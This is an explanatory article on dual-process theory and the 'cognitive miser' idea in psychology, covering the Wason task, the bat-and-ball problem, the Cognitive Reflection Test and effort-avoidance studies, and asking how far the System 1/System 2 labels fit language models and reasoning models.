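# Dual-process theory and the cognitive miser applied to language models: do they fit, and what would human-like efficiency be?

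## What are System 1, System 2 and a reasoning model?

Dual-process theory is a family of psychological theories that divide thinking into two kinds, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Most people know these as System 1 and System 2, the names that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman used in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Since late 2024, several companies have offered models that write out long intermediate working before they answer. AI researchers now routinely describe these models as doing System 2 thinking, and models that answer at once as doing System 1 thinking.

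### Two kinds of thinking in people

Kahneman's 2002 Nobel lecture in economics, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, describes System 1 as fast, effortless, associative, and hard to control or change. System 2 is slower, works one step at a time, takes effort and can follow rules. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gives an example of each. Recognising your maths teacher when she walks into the classroom uses System 1, and it happens instantly, however clever or tired you are. Finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places without a calculator uses System 2, and you reach 138.43 only if you know a procedure and make the effort to carry it out.

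In Kahneman's account, System 1 produces impressions automatically, while a person reaches judgments explicitly and always with some involvement from System 2, even if it only accepts an impression unexamined. Kahneman called this language anthropomorphic, so it is safest to read "System 2 checks the answer" as short for "the person makes the effort to check". The border between the systems also moves with practice, since a chess master sees at a glance what a novice has to work out. To find out how much effort a task takes, experimenters can ask people to hold several digits in memory while they do it, which greatly worsens performance on effortful tasks but has little effect on easy ones.

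The distinction between intuition and reason is ancient, but the retrospective *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes* (2016) traces the first dual-process theory of reasoning to puzzles that the British psychologist Peter Wason began giving to intelligent adults around 1960. *In two minds* (Evans, 2003) describes one of them, the selection task. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7. Every card pairs a letter with a number, printed on opposite faces, and you have to pick the cards you would need to turn over to find out whether an A always has a 3 behind it. The answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Between 10 and 20 percent of people get this right. Most choose A alone, or A and 3.

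Jonathan Evans, who worked with Wason, attributed this to "matching bias", a tendency to pick the cards the rule mentions. The evidence is that when the rule is changed to say that an A never has a 3 behind it, people still choose A and 3. Those are now the correct cards, so people seem to reason better even though they are doing the same thing as before.

Wason and Evans proposed two processes in 1975 and held that the reasons people gave for their choices were rationalisations. In a later experiment, the researchers gave each group one of several solutions to a reasoning problem, said it was correct, and asked the group to justify it. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had received, and expressed confidence in those reasons. In this first version of the theory, slow thinking mostly served to justify conclusions already reached by fast thinking, and its now familiar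 role of finding the right answer came later.

Keith Stanovich used the names "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, applied them to twelve earlier theories that had their own pairs of terms, such as heuristic and analytic, tacit and explicit, or experiential and rational. They chose generic labels because the theories were similar but differed in detail. They used the distinction to explain who gets reasoning puzzles right. On a hard version of the card task, 17 of 214 students found the answer, and those 17 averaged 83 points more on the SAT, the American college admission test, than the rest. On a version about whether beer drinkers are over 21, 143 of 215 succeeded and the gap shrank to 36 points. Stanovich and West argued that ability matters most when the two systems suggest different answers, and in the beer version both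 suggest the same cards.

Theorists disagree about how the two kinds of thinking interact. In some theories they run side by side and compete. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a default-interventionist model, as Kahneman did, in which fast thinking supplies a default answer and slow thinking may or may not step in to change it. AI writers have mostly borrowed this version, but Evans and Stanovich define slow thinking more strictly than most of those writers do. For them it needs working memory (the small store of things a person can hold in mind at once) and involves "cognitive decoupling", the ability to entertain a supposition while keeping it apart from what one believes about the real world. They treat speed, consciousness, rule-following and even correctness as typical correlates, not defining features. They also write "Type 1" and "Type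 2" instead of "System 1" and "System 2", because "System 1" suggests a single mechanism where there are many. Other psychologists object to much more than the terminology.

### The bat-and-ball problem

The standard illustration of the default-interventionist model is Shane Frederick's bat-and-ball puzzle. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost?

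Almost everyone thinks first of 10 cents. Kahneman's explanation is that $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size for the answer. That is System 1's contribution, and it is wrong. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat $1.00, the difference between them is 90 cents. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat really does cost a dollar more, the bat costs $1.10 and the pair comes to $1.20. To get it right, write *x* for the price of the ball in cents:

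*x* + (*x* + 100) = 110, so 2*x* = 10 and *x* = 5.

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

System 2's job is to check the answer of 10 cents before the person gives it. A quick subtraction is enough to show that it is wrong, and Frederick notes that catching the error nearly amounts to solving the problem, since almost everyone who avoids 10 cents answers 5. Yet 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan gave the wrong answer. Kahneman concluded that these students had answered without checking, and that people "are not accustomed to thinking hard". Psychologists use the term "cognitive miser" for someone who can think a problem through but tends to avoid the effort. Kahneman's conclusion is an inference, though, because a wrong answer does not show whether the student had doubts.

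Frederick had better evidence that 10 cents comes to mind first. On some answer sheets people had crossed out 10 and written 5, but never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of others would solve the problem, while people who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because the wrong answer had tempted them too. People also did much better when no answer came easily to mind. Far more of them worked out that a bagel costs 12 cents when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel.

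Frederick combined the bat-and-ball puzzle with two similar ones to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one of them, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and people have to say when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47, but 24 comes to mind first. Of 3,428 people who took the test, most of them American students, 33 percent got no questions right and 17 percent got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where scores were highest, only 48 percent got all three. Andrew Meyer and Frederick studied the bat-and-ball problem again in 2023, in 59 studies with more than 73,000 participants. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, a fellow researcher's summary of their results, lists first among its lessons how strongly the intuitive wrong answer attracts people.

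### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so each new token takes one pass through it. In a standard model, every pass goes through the same layers, whether the next token completes a common phrase or answers a hard arithmetic problem, so the computation per token is nearly fixed. A model can use more computation on a problem by producing more tokens before the answer.

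The bat-and-ball problem shows the difference this makes. If the user asks for only the price, the network has to get from the question to "5" in the one or two passes after the question. If it can write first, it may produce an equation, then a simpler equation, then the answer. Every later pass takes the earlier lines as input, so the written steps serve as scratch paper. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and measure its length in reasoning tokens.

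Both kinds of answer can come from the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine what each pass computes. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski showed this when they gave puzzles like the lily-pad one to ten generations of OpenAI's models. Reese (2023) reports in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* that GPT-3 solved under 5 percent of them and never worked step by step. When the researchers added a sentence proposing to use algebra, without retraining the model, it wrote out steps every time and solved about 30 percent. The share of quick, intuitive-looking responses fell from about 80 percent to about 25 percent. Most of its answers were still wrong, even with the steps written out.

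A reasoning model is a language model that needs no such hint, because its developers have trained it to write a trace before it answers. They usually start from an ordinary language model and have it make many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, chiefly in mathematics and coding. Attempts that end in the correct answer earn a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make similar text more probable. In the simplest form of training, the reward depends only on the final answer, so it does not prescribe the trace's form or length. Long traces, in which the model tries one approach, rechecks a line and starts again, become common because they more often end in a correct answer. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) see a wider shift of emphasis in recent systems, from what a model learns in training to what happens when someone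 queries it.

Many reasoning models also have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, that lets the user ask for more or less reasoning. The setting may be given to the network as an instruction in its input, if the model has been trained to vary the length of its traces in response, or it may cap the number of reasoning tokens. Either way, the weights and the procedure of one pass per token stay the same. The setting changes how much text the model generates before the answer, which affects the waiting time and the price.

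### How the two vocabularies met

Psychologists had linked fast thinking to neural networks well before AI researchers adopted the terms System 1 and System 2. Evans wrote in 2003 that the most commonly described System 1 processes come from associative learning of the kind neural networks do. The best-known example of an AI researcher borrowing the terms is "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning", a talk that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), gave in December 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Bengio argued that the networks of the day were good at what people do quickly and without awareness, such as recognising objects, and that the field should now aim at slow, sequential, conscious reasoning. He mostly proposed new ways for networks to represent and recombine knowledge.

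*A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the labels in a simpler sense that has become standard. (Test-time compute is the computation a model does while answering, as opposed to during training.) A System 1 model answers directly without showing intermediate steps, while a System 2 model writes out its reasoning and solves the task step by step. The survey classes a model that only writes a chain of thought as weak System 2, since one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Strong System 2 adds ways to recover, such as sampling many answers, correcting earlier steps, or searching through branching lines of argument. The survey's examples of System 2 thinking include OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

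Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, instead calls GPT-4, Claude and Llama "quintessential System 2 machines" because they generate text token by token. Roitman keeps "System 1" for specialised models that return a decision, such as spam or not spam, in one or a few passes, typically within 10 to 70 milliseconds. Ji and colleagues would therefore class a language model that immediately answers "10 cents" as System 1, while Roitman would class it as System 2. Both definitions sort models by how they produce their output, and neither includes Evans and Stanovich's two defining features, a demand on working memory and the ability to hold a supposition apart from belief. A model might have something like these features, but the labels alone do not establish that it does.

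In the default-interventionist account, a person already has an answer and may or may not check it. A language model produces the first word of a direct answer and the thousandth word of a trace by the same operation, and experiments are needed to tell whether anything in it corresponds to the default answer or to the decision to check. Human-like efficiency could mean spending effort where people spend it or making the best use of limited computation, and a model could achieve either without the other. On the bat-and-ball problem, a student who answers 10 cents saves some effort but gets the price wrong, while a model that writes two thousand tokens to reach 5 cents gets it right with many times the computation needed.

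## Does dual-process theory hold up as an account of people?

Psychologists have disputed dual-process theory for about as long as it has been popular, and researchers need to settle what System 2 is in people before they can usefully look for it in a machine. Much of the dispute concerns the long lists of properties, such as speed, effort and awareness, that theorists used to distinguish fast thinking from slow. Keren and Schul objected in 2009 that these properties do not reliably occur together. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer pointed out in 2011 that six either-or properties can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and that only two of these combinations would ever occur if the properties always went together. Evans and Stanovich answered these and other critics in their 2013 defence of the theory, and they accept much of what the critics observed.

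### Defining features and correlates

Evans and Stanovich argue that to claim there are two types of thinking, one needs only a single property that every instance of one type has and every instance of the other lacks. The other properties can be correlates. They define Type 2 by its use of working memory and cognitive decoupling, and Type 1 by autonomy, which means that the process runs whenever its trigger appears and needs little or no controlled attention. For example, a fluent reader who glances at a shop sign reads it whether she wants to or not.

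The definition of Type 1 is looser than that of Type 2. Autonomous processes include some emotional reactions, inborn special-purpose mechanisms, unconscious learning, and skills practised until they became automatic, and these may have nothing in common except being autonomous. *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing* gives the same definition of Type 1 and treats sustained decoupling as the key feature of Type 2.

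Under these definitions, a quick answer can still be a Type 2 answer, because people can do Type 2 reasoning hastily. Evans and Stanovich expect Type 1 answers to be right in what they call benign environments, where long practice has taught people which cues to trust, and often wrong in hostile ones, such as a supermarket designed to exploit quick choices.

A good part of their evidence comes from experiments on belief bias. Participants judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises, and the experimenters separately varied whether it did follow and whether it was believable. Suppose, for example, that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. Does it follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes? It does not, because for all the premises tell us every addictive thing could be a cigarette, but most people accept the conclusion, presumably because they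 know it to be true. In three experiments from 1983, these shares of participants accepted each kind of argument as valid:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Both logic and belief clearly affect the answers. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer countered that one rule-following process could produce this pattern if two of its rules conflicted, and Evans and Stanovich concede that figures like these establish two influences, not two processes. They base their case instead on experiments that interfere with deliberation. People given a deadline, or something to hold in memory, rely more on belief and less on logic. If the interference only made the task harder, people should guess more, and both influences should weaken. Brain imaging also shows different areas active when people answer by logic than when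 they answer by belief.

This is good evidence that something changes when people cannot deliberate, but a single process that falls back on less demanding rules when resources run short could produce the same shift. Evans and Stanovich find that explanation implausible, partly because most people can explain the reasoning behind a right answer, whereas they know of no participant who has given belief bias as the reason for a wrong one.

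### Single-process rivals

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer propose that intuitive and deliberate judgments both come from applying rules. Evans and Stanovich answer that any process a computer can simulate follows rules in some sense, so calling both kinds of judgment rule-based doesn't settle whether their mechanisms differ. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich's defence of dual-process theory, argues that they revive distinctions they had earlier rejected and that their default-interventionist model is similar to the single-process theory they oppose.

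A single process might even explain the bat-and-ball error. If the bat costs *x* cents and the ball costs *y* cents, then *x* + *y* = 110 and *x* − *y* = 100, and subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2*y* = 10. Someone who subtracts 100 from 110 and answers 10 has done this step correctly but hasn't halved the result. Oaksford (2023), in *Could Bayesian cognitive science undermine dual-process theories of reasoning?*, suggests on these grounds that the wrong answer and the right one come from the same process, which some people don't finish. The explanation works less well for the lily-pad problem, because halving 48 is not a step towards the correct answer, 47.

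Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, recommend giving up the two systems. They say nobody has shown that speed, effort and intention vary together closely enough to form a single dimension, and they cite fast processes that people intend and spontaneous ones that take effort. They suggest replacing the two systems with a model by Lieder and colleagues, in which people learn from experience how worthwhile different amounts of effort are in a given kind of situation and use this to decide how hard to think. The fast but intended processes are a weak objection to Evans and Stanovich, who treat speed as a correlate of Type 1 processing, not part of its definition. The spontaneous but effortful ones are a stronger objection, because they seem to be autonomous like Type 1 and demanding like Type 2.

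Sherman and Klein (2023), in *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, add a problem case of the opposite kind, an experienced driver who needs little attention to drive but still has to intend to do it. They attribute such problems to confusing what a process does, such as suppressing a response, with the conditions it needs, such as spare attention. Theorists tend to assume that a given kind of process always needs certain conditions, though they could measure whether it does. Sherman and Klein still think the two systems are a helpful way to think about behaviour, though rarely an accurate description of it.

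### Exclusivity and the two-response experiments

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, criticizes the exclusivity assumption, which holds that some answers can come only from deliberation. His criticism applies whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree, a question he leaves open. He illustrates the assumption with two trays of marbles. The small one holds 10 marbles, 1 of them red, and the large one holds 100, 9 of them red. You win a prize if you draw a red marble. The small tray gives you a 10 percent chance and the large one 9 percent, but people often choose the large tray because it has more red marbles. On the traditional account, only deliberation leads people to compare proportions, so anyone who chooses the small tray must first have felt drawn to the large one and then corrected the impulse.

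Two-response experiments test whether people go through that sequence. Participants first give whatever answer comes to mind, usually under a tight deadline, while holding something in memory, or both. They then see the problem again and can take as long as they like to give a final answer. If exclusivity holds, most people who end up right should have started out wrong. De Neys reports that in studies using the bat-and-ball problem and other classic puzzles, people who ended up right had typically been right the first time.

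He gives no overall rate. He accepts that some people correct themselves, as the crossed-out 10s on Frederick's answer sheets suggest, but considers them the exception. The finding concerns only people who end up right, so it is compatible with most people thinking of 10 cents and staying with it.

Studies that restrict deliberation without asking for a second answer support the same conclusion. Lawson, Larrick and Soll found in 2020 that such restrictions lowered average accuracy on a wide range of classic bias tasks from 62 to 52 percent, so people still got about half of the answers right. People who give the wrong answer also seem to partly notice the problem. De Neys compares the original trays with a version in which the large tray holds 11 red marbles, so that the number and the proportion favour the same tray. In studies with such pairs, people who fall for the misleading version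 tend to take longer over it and feel less confident than on the harmless one, even when a deadline or a memory load leaves them little room to deliberate. A few studies did not find this.

If the right answer often comes first, the link between ability and reasoning needs another explanation. Stanovich and West assumed that more able students are better at overriding a tempting answer. Newer results suggest that these students more often have the right intuition to begin with, though De Neys wants further tests. Deliberation still seems to help people justify their answers. In one study by Bago and De Neys, people whose first answer was right often struggled to justify it, while those who reached the right answer after reflection usually could. Some quick correct answers may depend on surface features of a problem that merely correlate with the right conclusion.

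A defender of exclusivity can always say that participants deliberated a little before the deadline. De Neys replies that shorter deadlines and heavier cognitive loads typically leave the results unchanged, but he admits that no agreed threshold separates intuition from deliberation, so experiments can never completely rule out exclusivity. Sherman and Klein similarly complain that whenever an experiment seems to show deliberation, De Neys can attribute the result to an automatic version of it that nobody measured.

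Dewey, in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, would weaken exclusivity instead of dropping it. Intuition might produce both 10 cents and 5 cents as possible answers, while only deliberation leads people to choose 5. Dewey does not think the evidence supports even that as a strict rule, and proposes sorting answers by whether people are more likely to choose them by intuition or by deliberation. Researchers need some such sorting before they can compare, for example, brain activity during intuition and deliberation.

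Research on how people track one another's beliefs gives better evidence for exclusivity. *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking* (Low, Butterfill and Michael, 2023) describes experiments in which a character has a false belief about where an object is. Three-year-olds look towards the place where the character will search, but give the wrong answer when asked to predict it. When the false belief is about which object is which, three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults all look towards the wrong place, while spoken answers improve with age as usual. The fast process seems unable to handle mistakes about identity at any age, so a correct prediction has to come from the slow one.

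De Neys replies that successful mindreading without deliberation supports his case, and that he never claimed the fast and slow processes overlap completely. This reply addresses the evidence about location better than the evidence about identity. He also accepts that exclusivity may hold in some domains.

Feiman (2023), in *Conflict paradigms cannot reveal competence*, objects to studying reasoning with puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer, comparing it to studying walking by chaining weights to people's ankles. The psychologist Jean Piaget showed children two matching rows of coins, spread one row out, and asked whether the rows still had the same number. Children as old as six said no, and Piaget concluded that they could not reason about number separately from length. Later experimenters removed the misleading cue and found that much younger children could. Most of the evidence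 for and against exclusivity comes from tempting puzzles, so it shows a good deal about how temptation interferes with reasoning but much less about how people reason without it.

### The switch problem

Exclusivity also makes it hard to explain how anyone knows when to deliberate. De Neys works through the usual answers:

- The person deliberates on noticing that the quick answer conflicts with the considered one. But to notice the conflict, the person must already have worked out the considered answer, which is the very deliberation that the conflict was meant to prompt.
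- A light, cheap check detects the conflict. If a light check is enough to find the considered answer, that answer never needed hard thinking. If it is not enough, the check has nothing to compare the quick answer with.
- A third system compares the two answers. It has to wait for the considered answer too.
- Both kinds of thinking always run side by side. People then lose the saving in effort that fast thinking was supposed to bring, and either wait for the slow answer every time or act without knowing whether the two agree.
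- People never switch unless something outside them prompts it. This is coherent, but it cannot explain those who correct themselves unaided.

De Neys's solution is that both answers can come to mind intuitively, so a person can notice the conflict without deliberating first. Frankish (2023), in *Toward dual-process theory 3.0*, points out that De Neys's argument doesn't require this much. De Neys's own account allows a single weak answer, or none at all, to trigger deliberation too, and in those cases the right answer might still be one that only deliberation can reach. Low and colleagues suggest that deliberation can also start when a person feels that their thinking has stopped going smoothly. De Neys responds that they still have to explain why it stops going smoothly when nothing outside the person has changed.

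### De Neys's working model

In the model that De Neys builds on this solution, a problem brings one or more answers to mind, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Strength depends mostly on practice, which is why an adult simply knows that 3 × 10 is 30 while an eight-year-old may have to add three tens. If two answers have strengths *I*₁ and *I*₂, the person's uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|.

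Deliberation starts when *U* rises above a threshold and stops when it falls below it again.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 (De Neys does not fix a value). If 10 cents has a strength of 0.9 for someone and 5 cents has 0.2, *U* is 0.3 and the person answers 10 cents, perhaps with slight unease. For someone else the strengths are 0.8 and 0.7, so *U* is 0.9 and deliberation begins. If this person does a quick subtraction and the strength of 10 cents falls to 0.1, *U* drops to 0.4 and the person stops and answers 5 cents. If the person instead looks for a reason to favour 10 cents and finds none, its strength may fall only to 0.7. The two answers are then equally strong, so *U* rises to 1 and deliberation continues.

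De Neys presents the formula as a first sketch and points out that two faint answers with strengths of 0.1 produce as much uncertainty as two compelling ones with strengths of 0.9. He suggests fixing this by multiplying by both strengths, so that *U* = (1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|) × *I*₁ × *I*₂, which gives 0.01 for the faint pair and 0.81 for the compelling one. But when no answer comes to mind, both strengths are 0 and so is *U*, which means that a person who met an entirely new problem would never start thinking about it.

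Another problem with the original formula is that a person whose doubts never settle would think forever. *We know what stops you from thinking forever* (Ackerman and Morsanyi, 2023) describes a model in which people demand less confidence as time passes, and give up or ask for help when they reach a time limit. De Neys agrees that a mechanism like this might solve the problem.

Research on anchoring counts against the idea that uncertainty drives deliberation. People who consider a starting number before estimating a quantity tend to stay too close to that number. Lee and Morewedge (2023), in *Correction, uncertainty, and anchoring effects*, report that people find a wider range of values plausible for larger quantities. They put a small serving of McDonald's fries at about 141 to 223 calories, and a large one at 267 to 423. If uncertainty led to more deliberation, people should move further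 from the starting number when the range is wider, but they move about as far as before relative to the size of the quantity. De Neys uses "uncertainty" to mean a close contest between particular answers, which is not quite the same as a wide range of plausible values, so the result weakens his model without refuting it.

### System 2 as a virtual system

Frankish agrees with De Neys that intuitive processes start and stop deliberation, and proposes that they also carry it out. He calls System 2 a "virtual system", meaning it has no separate machinery in the brain and consists of activities that System 1 generates. His example is long division. To divide 7,452 by 12 on paper, you write the numbers in a set layout that turns one hard problem into several easy ones. You see that 12 goes into 74 six times, write down the 6 and the remainder, and continue until you reach 621. The procedure is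 slow and takes effort, although you solve each step at a glance. Frankish thinks all deliberation works this way, usually with inner speech or mental images in place of pencil and paper.

This would explain why deliberation burdens working memory, since people have to keep the words or images in mind, and why they can report their reasoning afterwards, since they can remember them. It would be hard to tell apart from Evans and Stanovich's view. They hold that two true types of processing must involve distinct brain systems, and they cite imaging studies in support. But on Frankish's account, deliberation draws on working memory and language as well as on System 1, so he would also expect extra brain areas to become active. They disagree about whether the individual steps of deliberation differ in kind from intuition.

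### What a test can look for

Someone who wants to look for two kinds of thinking elsewhere, in a language model for instance, can set the correlates aside and work from a shorter list:

- An autonomous process runs whenever its trigger appears, whatever the thinker is trying to do, and a second task hardly disturbs it.
- A deliberate process needs working memory. Taking that resource away makes answers shift towards a particular default instead of scattering at random.
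- A deliberate thinker can reason from a supposition it takes to be false, and can keep the supposition and its beliefs from contaminating each other.
- In the default-interventionist version, an answer is also available before deliberation begins, and whatever starts the deliberation does not depend on its result.

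## What does it mean to call people cognitive misers?

Calling someone a cognitive miser is a claim about their motivation. A student who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem is a miser only if she could have done better but avoided the effort. Dual-process theory does not settle whether people are misers, because they might have two kinds of thinking and enjoy the slow kind, or have only one kind and be reluctant to do much of it.

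### From naive scientist to motivated tactician

The idea comes from research on how people judge one another. In 1958 the psychologist Fritz Heider described the ordinary person as a naive scientist, who looks for the causes of other people's behaviour by weighing the evidence. Later experiments made this look too generous. People tend to attribute what someone does to character and neglect the circumstances, so they assume a driver who cuts in front of them is rude and don't consider that he may be hurrying to a hospital. Meanwhile Kahneman and Amos Tversky were showing how often people use shortcuts to judge probabilities and quantities.

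Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor drew on both lines of research when they introduced the term "cognitive miser" in 1984. They wrote that people have a limited capacity to process information and so "take shortcuts whenever they can". A miser may ignore some of the information or rely too heavily on one familiar piece of it, such as a stereotype. Fiske and Taylor thought taking shortcuts was rational given how much information people have to deal with, so they did not mean the name as an insult.

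Their theory originally left out motivation, which was a serious gap because people think harder about buying a car than about buying toothpaste. Fiske, Taylor, Arie Kruglanski and others later replaced the miser with the motivated tactician, who chooses between shortcuts and careful analysis according to the goal and how much it matters. The same person might therefore act like Heider's scientist in one decision and like a miser in another.

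Research on effort fits the tactician better than the miser. Brehm and Self proposed in 1989 that people try harder as a task gets harder, but only while success is possible and worth the effort. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) describes an experiment in which people did an easy, moderate, difficult or impossible mental task, with effort measured by the response of the heart and blood vessels. Effort rose with difficulty over the first three versions, and people held back only on the impossible one.

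### Why people get reasoning problems wrong

Saving effort does not always lead to mistakes. Lau and Redlawsk, who study elections, found that shortcuts generally make political experts more likely to vote correctly and novices less likely. Knowledge is also important in Stanovich's analysis of reasoning errors in *Overcoming Miserly Processing*. He argues that to solve a problem with a tempting wrong answer, people need the relevant knowledge, which he calls mindware. They must also detect that the tempting answer conflicts with this knowledge, and override that answer with a better one.

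People can fail the bat-and-ball problem at any of these points. A young child may not understand what "a dollar more" requires. An adult who does understand it may write down 10 cents and never notice the mistake. Another adult may sense that something is wrong and write 10 cents anyway. The child is not being miserly, since more effort would not supply the missing knowledge. Stanovich counts both adults as misers because they settled for the process that took the least effort.

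The uneasy adult may not be a cognitive miser, however. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, an interview with the newsletter Beautiful Minds, Stanovich explains that cognitive decoupling takes up a lot of mental capacity, and he conjectures that intelligence tests largely measure how well a person can sustain it. Someone who starts to correct their first answer but loses track halfway has reached the limit of their ability, yet their answer sheet looks the same as that of someone who never tried.

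Stanovich agrees with De Neys that right answers can come quickly, but he warns that people can also reach wrong ones by thinking long and hard with bad ideas. He calls these ideas contaminated mindware and blames them for widespread belief in things like ghosts and astrology. More effort or intelligence would not necessarily help, and he reports that the tendency to favour one's own side of an argument is unrelated to intelligence.

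### What the Cognitive Reflection Test measures

Intelligence tests are a poor way to find cognitive misers, because people taking one know they should do their best. People's best performance may be only loosely related to their usual performance. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli found in 1988 that supermarket cashiers' top speed was only very weakly related to their normal speed. The Cognitive Reflection Test looks more promising, since nothing in the questions warns people that their first answer is wrong.

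In 2011, Stanovich and two colleagues gave the test to 346 students, along with 15 well-known judgement and decision problems (on the gambler's fallacy and sunk costs, for instance), five logic problems, two parts of an intelligence test, three tests of attention and memory, and questionnaires about thinking style. More than half of the students (56 percent) got none of the test's three questions right, and 7 percent got all three. Yet their scores predicted performance on the other reasoning problems better than any other measure did, with a correlation of 0.49.

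The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in reasoning scores each set of measures explained. The intelligence test accounted for 17 percent, the attention and memory tests for another 6 and the questionnaires for another 2. The Cognitive Reflection Test, added last, accounted for a further 11 percent. They concluded that it captures a tendency towards miserly thinking that intelligence tests do not measure.

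That 11 percent could reflect something else, most obviously skill with numbers. The intelligence test covered only vocabulary and visual patterns, and the memory test required nothing harder than adding single digits. Several of the reasoning problems involved probabilities, so students who were good with numbers had an advantage on both of the measures being compared.

Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026) review this objection in *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, along with newer versions of the test that need little maths. These versions still predict how well people override a first impression in other tasks, so numeracy cannot be the whole explanation. The original questions are also famous, and people who have seen them before score higher. Stanovich's group published four replacements in 2014, and Weatherhead and colleagues have put together four less familiar ones.

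They gave these to 473 adults in Britain and the United States, who also described what they would do in two awkward situations. In one, a popular health influencer casts doubt on a medicine the person's doctor has prescribed. People with higher scores were more likely to consult official sources or go straight to whoever the claim was about, but they did not reach different decisions from people with lower scores.

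One would expect a reflective person to check claims, but none of this shows that low scorers could have done better. Rachev, Peycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Does performance on the cognitive reflection test indicate cognitive miserliness?*, tested this more directly with a prediction from Stanovich's model. Working memory should mainly help people who are trying to override the tempting answer. It should therefore matter more for slow answers than for fast ones, and more when the experimenters warn people about the trap, since people then don't have to detect it themselves.

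The first of two studies gave some support to the prediction about slow answers, but the second, meant to confirm it, gave none. Neither study supported the prediction about warnings. People with more working memory simply did better. Failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding one, but ability seems to explain a good part of low scores.

### Paying to avoid effort

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by letting people choose between two tasks that they are able to do. Kool and colleagues (2010) introduced the demand-selection task for this purpose. Participants repeatedly choose between two patterns, and each choice brings up a digit. Depending on its colour, they judge either whether the digit is odd or even or whether it is above or below 5. The kind of judgement changes 10 percent of the time with one pattern and 90 percent of the time with the other, which is more demanding.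 Kool's instructions, reused in *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance*, don't mention this difference. They tell participants only that they can switch whenever they like and can choose one option more often if it begins to seem preferable.

*The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* describes an unusually large version of the experiment, with 811 people. On average they chose the easier pattern 65 percent of the time. They were nearly as accurate on the harder one (93 percent against 95 percent), so most of them were avoiding something they could do. People with higher IQs avoided it slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), which is the opposite of what one would expect if people avoided it because they found it too difficult. But people can avoid the harder pattern only once they notice which one it is, and those with higher IQs may notice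 sooner.

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured how much money people would give up to avoid mental effort. They used a memory task called the N-back, in which letters appear one at a time and people judge whether each one matches the letter shown N places earlier. The 1-back is easy, but the 4-back requires holding the last four letters in mind and updating them every few seconds.

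After practising each level, 25 younger and 25 older adults chose between repeating a hard level for $2 and repeating the 1-back for less, starting at $1. The offer for the 1-back then rose by 50 cents if they chose the hard level and fell by 50 cents if they chose the 1-back. The change halved after each choice, and after six choices the two offers were about equally attractive. Participants then carried out one of their choices for real money, and their pay depended on keeping up the effort, not on their score.

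Dividing the final offer for the easy task by $2 gives the value of the hard offer as a share of its face value. For the 4-back, this averaged 0.49 among the younger adults, so they valued $2 for the 4-back the same as 98 cents for the 1-back and would give up $1.02 to avoid the harder task. The average was 0.20 among the older adults, who would give up $1.60. The value fell steadily as the task got harder, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and speed, so people were not just avoiding mistakes. It also fell faster for the older adults after the same adjustment, which means that some people can mind the same work more than others do.

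This procedure, known as effort discounting, could measure how much people dislike effort but not how much they like it. The offer for the easy task could never rise above $2, so someone who preferred the 4-back at equal pay because they liked the challenge looked the same as someone who had no preference.

### Does thinking feel unpleasant?

To find out whether people dislike mental effort or merely avoid it, David and colleagues combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people, including students, surgeons and fighter pilots, did 358 different tasks. Participants rated how hard they had worked and how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed" they had felt. On a 100-point scale, a task that scored one point higher for effort scored 0.85 points higher for these feelings. The link held whether or not people had a university education, and whether or not they had training in the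 task. Of 15 such factors, only the continent made a clear difference, and the link was weaker but still strong in Asia. David and colleagues concluded that mental effort is inherently unpleasant.

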